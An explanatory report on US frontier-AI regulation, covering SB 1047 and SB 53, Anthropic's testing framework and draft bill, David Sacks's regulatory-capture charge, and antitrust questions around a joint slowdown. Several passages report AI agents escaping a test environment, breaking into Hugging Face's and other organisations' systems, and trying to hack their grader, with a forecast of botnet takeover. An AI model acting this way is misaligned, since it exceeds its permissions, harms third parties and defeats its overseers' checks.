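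The bill would have required a developer to write and follow a safety plan, protect the model from theft, be able to shut down the copies it controlled, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state could have sued if a developer broke these rules and harm followed. The bill did not require a licence, and in August legislators removed a provision that would have created a state agency to oversee frontier models.

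Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, supported the bill. So did Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to obey it. Anthropic, a rival developer founded by former OpenAI employees, asked for changes and got many of them, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever its engineers lived, and that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. He agreed that a federal law would be better, but did not expect Congress to pass one. Two former OpenAI employees pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and now opposed an actual bill.

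Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Ng and LeCun also opposed the bill. So the people who had accused OpenAI of using regulation to shut out open-source competitors now agreed with it. They feared the bill would make developers liable for what strangers did with a model after downloading it.

SB 1047 would have been a poor barrier against newcomers, because it exempted a start-up that spent $20 million on a model, while OpenAI would have had to pay for audits and risk lawsuits. Even a company that mainly wanted such a barrier might therefore not have welcomed the bill or asked for amendments. OpenAI's opposition is evidence against the idea that it wanted any regulation it could get. The company may still have been acting in its own interests, since most businesses resist costly rules.

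The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The history of GPT-2 gives this some support. Karpathy estimated that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 2.5 every year. If the same happened to a $100 million model, someone could build its equal five years later for about $1 million, far below the bill's threshold. But the first model with a new dangerous ability would probably still be expensive, so the bill would have covered it. Adding rules for small models that proved dangerous would have answered Newsom's objection better than rejecting the rules for large ones.

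### From a licence to a voluntary partnership

OpenAI had told Wiener that it wanted federal rules, and it described them in March 2025, when the White House was preparing a plan for AI. The company asked the White House to protect developers from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. In exchange, companies could voluntarily cooperate with the federal government, for instance by letting it test their models. The company argued that conflicting state laws would slow American developers while China caught up.

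OpenAI was asking the government to override compulsory state laws in favour of an arrangement that companies could decline to join. A single national standard has advantages, since a company with 20 employees can hardly follow 50 different laws and a dangerous model can cause harm across state borders. But these are reasons to replace state rules with binding federal ones, not with a voluntary arrangement.

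In May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate again and said that, to stay ahead, the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) described this testimony as very different from the 2023 appearance. The new administration cared more about competing with China than about safety rules, so Altman may have been asking for what seemed achievable. But a preference for federal rules cannot explain why the company had stopped asking for compulsory ones.

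The industry wanted Congress to block state AI laws. The House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of them for ten years, but that July the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

OpenAI then made a narrower request in August, asking Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or agreed to safety testing with a federal agency. OpenAI had already done both. The change would have spared every large developer some duplicated paperwork, and any competitor could have qualified the same way. It would have protected Californians only if the European code and the federal tests were strict enough, and the federal agreements were voluntary.

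## Anthropic: restricted models and compulsory testing, 2025 to 2026

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, an AI safety bill, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 is much less demanding of developers, with no shutdown requirement or compulsory audit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had endorsed SB 53 three weeks before the signing. Over the next fourteen months, the company kept one of its own models from the public, asked Congress for compulsory testing, and had to withdraw two models because of a government order.

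### What SB 53 requires

The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its main duties apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company has to:

- publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model
- tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger
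- let employees report serious dangers without punishment

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

Anthropic already published a safety framework and reports on its models, so SB 53 required little change from it. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic called the computing threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests. The law was typical of the period. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed.

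Anthropic already met the standard it called for in SB 53, but the law does little to hinder its competitors. Each company writes its own framework, so a rival doesn't have to match Anthropic's precautions, which is more of a problem for the public than for the rival.

### Sacks and Clark

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that people should be afraid of AI as well as hopeful about it. David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

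Clark called the attack perplexing and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many questions. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered more fully a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had no reason to hurt start-ups because they were among its most important customers. This is a good answer for start-ups that buy Claude, but those that want to compete with it are in a different position.

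Sacks was right that Anthropic had encouraged state laws. It supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and later a law in Illinois, and Amodei had publicly opposed the plan to block state AI laws without passing a federal one. But these were only three of the hundreds of AI bills states were considering, and all three dealt with the largest developers.

### A model for approved users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to everyone. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Such a model helps attackers as well as defenders, because both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or repair it.

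Anthropic gave access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Participants included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for it. The aim was to let them start repairs before attackers had anything comparable.

Like OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic announced an impressive product by explaining why people couldn't have it. But this time outsiders could verify much of the claim, because a software company can check whether a reported flaw is real. An incident at OpenAI also supported the general worry. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 some of OpenAI's models escaped the test environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging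 Face, another AI company. OpenAI had no reason to invent this incident, since it was embarrassing and helped a competitor's argument.

It is harder to say whether a company should choose who gets such a tool. A small software maker left out of the programme needed to find the flaws in its software as much as Microsoft did, and nobody outside Anthropic could overrule a refusal. A public body could have set the criteria and heard appeals, but no American agency had that job in April 2026, and waiting for one would have delayed repairs.

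Anthropic later offered the same underlying model in two forms. According to its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is available to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Most customers can therefore buy the model, and some need to show why they want the stronger version, but Anthropic both sells the model and decides who qualifies for that version.

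One restriction looks more like a self-exempting position. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) mentions that Anthropic limits the use of Fable 5 for developing frontier AI, work that Anthropic does with its own models. The company's safety reason is that it fears AI will speed up AI research faster than anyone can manage, but the restriction also denies a useful tool to potential competitors.

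### An aviation authority for AI

By June 2026 Anthropic had decided that publishing safety plans was no longer enough. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models threatened the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. He added that dangerous biological abilities might soon follow. He therefore wanted a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests aircraft designs. The regulator would have the power to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model.

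Amodei explained the timing by saying that a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary rules, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up most of the effort. This is a fair reason for starting with disclosure, but waiting also meant that the company asked for binding rules only once it was one of the largest developers and could easily afford to comply with them.

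Anthropic (2026) published the details the same day as its *Advanced AI Framework*. A covered developer would have to:

1. Test its models for four kinds of danger: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system, and automated research that could worsen the other three.
2. Publish a report on its overall risks at least every six months.
3. Within six months of the law's enactment, start hiring at least one qualified outside evaluator, with access to its most capable models and to the uncensored version of its reports.
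4. Let the evaluator publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions.
5. Protect its models from theft, and report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days.

Companies might look for the most lenient evaluator. The framework suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, with money from a common industry fund. These measures would have answered most of the objections to Mattel's toy laboratories. But they are suggestions, and a law could provide for outside evaluators without including these measures.

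The framework also makes it harder to block a model than the essay's comparison with aircraft implies. An airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. Under the framework, a developer could normally release a model without waiting for approval. The agency could act if the developer had skipped a required step, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment had found a significant catastrophic risk. It could not act on its own opinion of the danger, and depending on which option Congress chose, it might also have to persuade a court first.

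Even so, this proposal was stronger than OpenAI's. OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, did not let the outside evaluator block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute adds that most of what such a system needs, including the evaluators, does not yet exist.

### The June order

On 12 June, two days after Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Kahn describes the measure as a temporary restriction on foreign access to Fable 5, and reports that the British government began studying how losing American models would affect its economy.

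The administration had issued an executive order that month describing a voluntary system in which developers would show the government their models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the export controls had much the same effect. OpenAI, too, initially limited the release of its next model at the government's request.

This counts against the theory that Anthropic was arranging a regulator for its competitors. Anthropic asked for a power to block dangerous models, then found that an administration it had quarrelled with already had such a power through export controls. Those controls had none of the protections in Anthropic's framework, which would have confined the agency to the four dangers, required it to treat equally capable models alike, and given developers a quick appeal to the courts.

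Anthropic had asked for a different system, with more protection for itself, so the order did not prove that the company had been disinterested. But the order gave Anthropic a reason to fear arbitrary power, and that fear probably influenced what the company did next.

### A "DMV for AI"

The argument with Sacks resumed in August. Gavin Baker, an investor, said on a podcast Sacks co-hosts that he had heard from people he trusted that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's claim was hearsay, and the part of the exchange about regulation was more useful.

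Sacks repeated his charge that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow. Amodei replied to Baker in a long post on X that it was too simple to see all regulation as capture or all of it as a restraint on corporate power, because its effect depends on the content of the rules. He wrote that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller ones an advantage, usually by exempting firms with low revenue, low training costs or less capable models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the technology, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing.

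In response to the post, Sacks called the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while Chinese developers carried on. He said Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", while his own side thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

Kahn sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though big chains can follow food safety rules more easily. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist. But training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant, so the AI industry would have few competitors left if a rule did drive some out. Sacks's objection about a queue is weaker against the June framework, which doesn't require approval before each release, than against the FAA comparison Amodei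 used to promote it.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The company said the draft put its June framework into legislative language, but the draft was more lenient than the framework on several points.

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Independent of the developer, with licences or ratings suggested | Register with the Commerce Department, with no licence or set standards |
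| Who pays them | Pooled or public funding suggested | The developer may, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Blocking a model | By the agency or through a court | Only through a court |
| State laws on frontier AI | Kept unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overridden |

Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only if it showed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

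Safety advocates were furious about the draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. That bill would license evaluators, while Anthropic's would let them vouch for themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that under Anthropic's bill evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Even an honest evaluator might lose customers by being strict.

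The critics also objected to the court procedure. The judge would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This omission may matter less than it seems, because a judge who had just found an imminent threat to 50 lives would be unlikely to ignore that threat. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. If a model can help design a biological weapon, blocking it only when somebody is about to use such a weapon is probably too late.

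Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces his defence, with objections, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the power to stop a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever did. He compared the procedure to emergency orders over workplace hazards. Mowshowitz replied that a workplace accident does limited damage, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should block first and argue in court afterwards.

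Mowshowitz is right about permanent harm, at least for the worst cases. But the June order shows why a company would want a judge involved. A reasonable compromise would let the agency block a model immediately for a few weeks, after which the agency would have to convince a court. Anthropic's June framework listed a similar arrangement among its options.

The draft would also have overridden California's SB 53 and similar laws, and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could have tightened the rules later. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" (also reported in Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*) and promised to revise it.

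On 17 October Sacks attacked the draft as too broad, writing that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He and the safety advocates could both have been right, since a bill can apply to too many companies and still do too little about the dangerous ones.

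The evidence supports the safety advocates' complaint better than it supports the idea of a plot against start-ups. The draft's weak evaluators and demanding court test would have protected OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. If this was capture, it was the kind that Carpenter and Moss think is now most common, in which an industry weakens a rule it says it supports.

### Five principles

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the sequel to a September essay that had called for slowing AI development. It lists five elements for a federal law:

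1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators must work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
4. A company must wait before it uses a new model to help develop the next one.
5. The government must be able to slow the frontier when safety requires it.

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the wait would last 60 to 90 days and that the government could block training or release. Amodei also changed the position on state laws. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the federal law should mainly be a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

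Anthropic itself adopted a short version of the fourth principle. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters' observation that this is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, comparing it to a driver near a cliff in thick fog slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

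The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days has an innocent explanation. A company that waits alone loses ground to competitors that don't, and a law would prevent this by making everyone wait. A legal wait would not obviously favour Anthropic, because the companies with the best models get the most help from them, so the wait would give slower competitors time to catch up.

A week later Amodei conceded two mistakes over the October draft, according to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news site's report on his post. He said Anthropic should not have presented the draft in a form that looked like a complete bill, and that its clause on state laws was too broad. He promised that the company would support bills based on the five principles. Congress had passed none of these proposals by then, so the promise was untested.

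### Who would have to pay

Sacks answered the November essay with his most precise version of the charge. He wrote that the costs of Amodei's plan "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses were adopting. He also objected that the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations was far too low, since the leading models used about 10<sup>27</sup>, a hundred times as many.

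He is right about the computing threshold taken alone. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost roughly $14 million. Plenty of start-ups can raise that much, and more will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would cost $1.4 billion at the same price.

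But the June framework covers a developer only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with a $14 million model and $20 million in sales would be exempt. A legislator who accepts Anthropic's argument should make sure that the final law keeps the revenue and spending tests, which protect such start-ups.

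The spending test does cover some newcomers, since a laboratory with rich investors and no product would come under the law once it spent more than $1 billion a year. This is sensible on safety grounds, because a dangerous model can escape or do harm before it earns any money.

Sacks's point about a single model family also has some merit, because a company with many different models would have more to test. The framework limits this extra testing by requiring a new report only for a model that is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones in a dangerous area, or has materially weaker safeguards. Customised versions of an old model with the same safeguards would not each need a new report. The twice-yearly risk report covers the whole company.

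The framework contains no estimate of what all this would cost. Suppose it came to $10 million a year for every covered company, and that all three companies below had trained a model above the computing threshold:

| Company's AI revenue | Annual cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million, with research spending under $1 billion | $0 | 0% |
| Just over $500 million | $10 million | 2% |
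| $50 billion | $10 million | 0.02% |

Sacks is right that a fixed cost weighs more on a smaller covered company, in this example a hundred times more. Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year by August 2026, so the cost would barely affect it. But the smallest company in the table gains an advantage over both of the others. The company in the middle is worst off, as the mid-sized meat packers and toymakers were.

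The abrupt threshold at $500 million might also encourage the middle company to stay just below it. If the company makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $50 million in sales to recover the $10 million. Congress could reduce this incentive by phasing in the duties or by paying for part of the testing of companies that have recently crossed the threshold.

The cost looks too small to help Anthropic in the way that Sacks suggests. Hviid and Olczak showed that raising fixed costs helps an incumbent only if a competitor leaves or never enters. With a 20 percent profit margin, the middle company would keep $90 million of its $100 million profit and would probably stay. A laboratory that spends just over $1 billion a year on research would pay another 1 percent.

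The answer changes if compliance costs $100 million, which is conceivable because the framework requires security strong enough to resist foreign spies and disloyal employees. That would take the middle company's entire profit but only 0.2 percent of the largest one's revenue. Anyone proposing such a law should therefore publish a cost estimate, and Congress should ask for it before setting the thresholds. The largest company would probably pay more than the smallest because it has more to protect, which would narrow the difference.

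### Open weights and borrowed models

Under the June framework, the government could in extreme cases order a company to restrict a model already in use. Anthropic could comply by switching off access to Claude, but an open-weight developer could not obey such an order, however much money it spent.

Under the framework, evaluators also judge a model with its safeguards in place. Fable passes more easily because Anthropic can block dangerous requests, whereas someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can often remove its safeguards. A careful evaluator would consider this, so two equally capable models could get different verdicts. This would favour companies that sell access, including Anthropic, but it reflects a real difference in risk.

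Amodei said in August that he wanted rules that left room for open-weight models while addressing their particular dangers. The revenue and spending thresholds leave room for small developers. A large developer could still release a model that evaluators found safe even without safeguards, but would have to withhold a dangerous one. Open-weight developers could fairly ask for a published standard, so they would know before training a model what it has to pass.

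Foreign developers are harder to regulate. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American law can more easily stop an American business from offering these models than stop the Chinese companies from publishing them. If the law bound only American developers, Anthropic and its customers would bear a burden that Chinese developers avoided.

Sacks was especially concerned about firms that adapt other people's models. For example, a bank might spend $200,000 training an open-weight model to read loan applications, when the original model took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. The framework applies to companies that "develop" models above the threshold, but it is unclear whether that includes the bank. The bank would be exempt anyway, because the revenue test counts only income from AI. A software company with $600 million in AI sales that adapted the same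 model might be covered.

California's failed SB 1047 offered a way to settle this, since it covered a modified model only if the modification cost more than $10 million. A similar clause would exempt almost all of the custom models that worry Sacks. It could also exempt models stripped of their safeguards, because removing safeguards can cost very little. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about small models that anyone can download and alter. For those, testing the original model with its safeguards removed makes more sense than inspecting every business that adapts it.

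Smaller firms can suffer even when a law doesn't cover them. If a start-up has built its product on Claude and the government blocks Claude, the start-up's product stops working. Anthropic's customers had already experienced some of this disruption under the June order. This risk is a reason to want clear rules and quick appeals.

### Money on both sides

Each side spends heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants light federal rules in place of state ones, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei wrote in June that the company also intended to spend a substantial amount supporting its testing proposal.

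Brockman's money complicates OpenAI's public position, because the company's leaders were asking for limits on AI in November 2026. Anthropic's gift is at least consistent with what the company says it wants. But the gift doesn't show that the company's proposals are good for the public, just as Philip Morris's lobbying didn't settle whether the FDA should regulate cigarettes.

In November 2025 The New York Times reported that Sacks held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies might help. The White House had given him ethics waivers, and he denied any conflict of interest. Many of his investments are in the kind of smaller company that he says Anthropic's rules would hurt, so he stands to gain from weak rules, as Anthropic might from badly designed ones.

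## The request to slow AI development jointly, autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that the leading AI companies slow down together. A joint slowdown would restrict the companies that asked for it, so it seems to be the opposite of exempting themselves. But competitors would have to agree on how much to produce, and such agreements run a serious risk of breaking American competition law. The companies therefore wanted an antitrust exemption, which would permit them to make an agreement that the law might otherwise forbid.

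### Amodei's plan

Amodei gave two reasons for the request in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. By his account, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading it. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

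Nobody can check a forecast like that in advance. The incidents behind it are better established, because competing companies disclosed their own. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta had reported a testing incident.

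Campaigners had called for a pause in 2023, but Amodei thought it would have made little sense then, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, and he compared studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. The models of 2026 had faults worth studying, so an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

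1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation, such as the AI testing group METR, the kind of access an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
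3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted companies to take enough time over each model to make it safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had, but he did not want them to stop training models.

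*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. On 29 September Altman said that OpenAI was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model. The company had halted the rollout of a new model the day before, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

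The third step had the least support. China and the United States agreed in late September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but President Trump was reluctant to go further. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said.

### When slowing down pays

An example shows why a company might refuse to slow down alone, and why regulators distrust companies that want to slow down together. Suppose four companies each plan to spend $8 billion on a new model, which would bring each of them $5 billion in extra sales to existing customers. A company that skips the model while the others go ahead also loses $10 billion in sales to them.

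If only one company skips the model, it saves $8 billion but gives up $15 billion in sales, so it ends up $7 billion worse off. If all four skip it, each saves $8 billion and gives up only $5 billion in sales, so each ends up $3 billion better off.

The first result supports Amodei. In an essay published in the summer, Anthropic argued that a company pausing alone would only change who was in front, and might let the least careful developers catch up. The 2023 campaign is some evidence for this. The Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, asked every laboratory to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused.

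The second result worries antitrust lawyers because the four companies gain $3 billion each by stopping even if the new model is perfectly safe, while their customers go without a better product. A company's willingness to join a slowdown therefore doesn't show that it believes in the danger.

Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but a shared limit best suits the company that is already ahead. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to go public.

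The profit disappears if a company outside the agreement is close behind, because that company can build the model and take customers from all four members. A slowdown among American companies would therefore be risky for them if Chinese developers carried on.

### How courts judge such an agreement

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts apply it in two ways. They judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. The Supreme Court has explained that such agreements are very likely to harm competition.

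A joint pause is, at least in form, an agreement to restrict output, because the companies promise not to develop or release products. A court might still use the rule of reason if judges had little experience with that type of arrangement, and this exception might help AI companies. A court might also use it if the product could not exist without some agreement among competitors, as when sports teams need common rules to play one another. AI companies would find that exception harder to use, since they have been selling competing models for years without agreeing on when to release them.

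Persuading a court to apply the rule of reason might not be enough. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not escape the law by arguing that it was harmful in their own industry.

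AI companies have a better argument than the engineers did. Somebody who hires an engineer can ask about the quality of the work, whereas a catastrophe caused by AI would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the company. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient for this reason. But a company's lawyers have to consider the years of litigation it would take to find out whether one would be. Even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, state attorneys general and private companies still could. Private plaintiffs can win three times their losses, as Litton did against AT&T.

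### Four kinds of pause

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. Everybody resumes once the failed model's developer has dealt with the danger. Felstead assesses the four versions they described:

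| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, since the companies have no agreement |
| Contract | The companies promise one another to pause | High |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Lower than for a contract, but still substantial |
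| Legal requirement | A law says when to pause | None |

The shared auditor does not remove the problem, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. But if the auditor applied fixed, objective tests, it would be harder for the companies to use the arrangement as they pleased.

Felstead found that, in all the privately organised versions, the measures that make a pause work best would also give a plaintiff excellent evidence of an illegal agreement. These measures are firm commitments by the companies, disclosure of failed tests to one another, verification that everyone has stopped, and penalties for anyone who hasn't.

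### What companies can already do together

Current law allows a good deal of joint safety work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Six large companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that shares some information about risks and pays for independent research. Congress extended a 1993 law to organisations that write technical standards, giving them the benefit of the rule of reason.

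A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission gives similar advisory opinions. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that these and other existing routes give AI companies more room to coordinate on safety than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests.

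Many antitrust specialists prefer this approach. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of experts whether companies that agreed to slow down should get special antitrust protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries had long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred direct regulation of AI. There are few published answers, and they come from a business lobby's own panel, but the lobby had no obvious reason to choose people hostile to business.

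Guidance would settle the easier cases, such as companies testing one another's models. It would offer less protection to an agreement to stop training, because a favorable letter from the Justice Department does not prevent a state or a competitor from suing. Companies that wanted a firm commitment from their rivals therefore had some reason to go to Congress.

### The Banks-Schiff bill

Two senators introduced a bill in July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presented the bill as a way to share information about threats, especially Chinese attempts to steal American models or copy them by distillation (training a new model on an existing one's answers). Google endorsed it, as did safety groups such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Encode's co-director said that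 companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" about threats.

The bill's text goes much further than sharing information. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI, on these conditions:

1. The agreement must have the "exclusive purpose" of reducing one of the security risks listed in the bill. Other purposes can make up no more than an insubstantial part of it.
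2. Before they start, the companies must give the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.
3. If somebody sues, the companies have to prove that they acted in good faith and for that purpose.

The risks listed in the bill include AI that helps make weapons, escapes human control, or improves itself in ways that make those dangers more likely. It could therefore have covered much of the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September.

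Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, defended a proposed bill of this kind as a way to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. The case is strong for sharing information. If one company discovers that thieves are copying its model through thousands of fake accounts and tells its competitors, they can look for the same accounts, and customers lose nothing.

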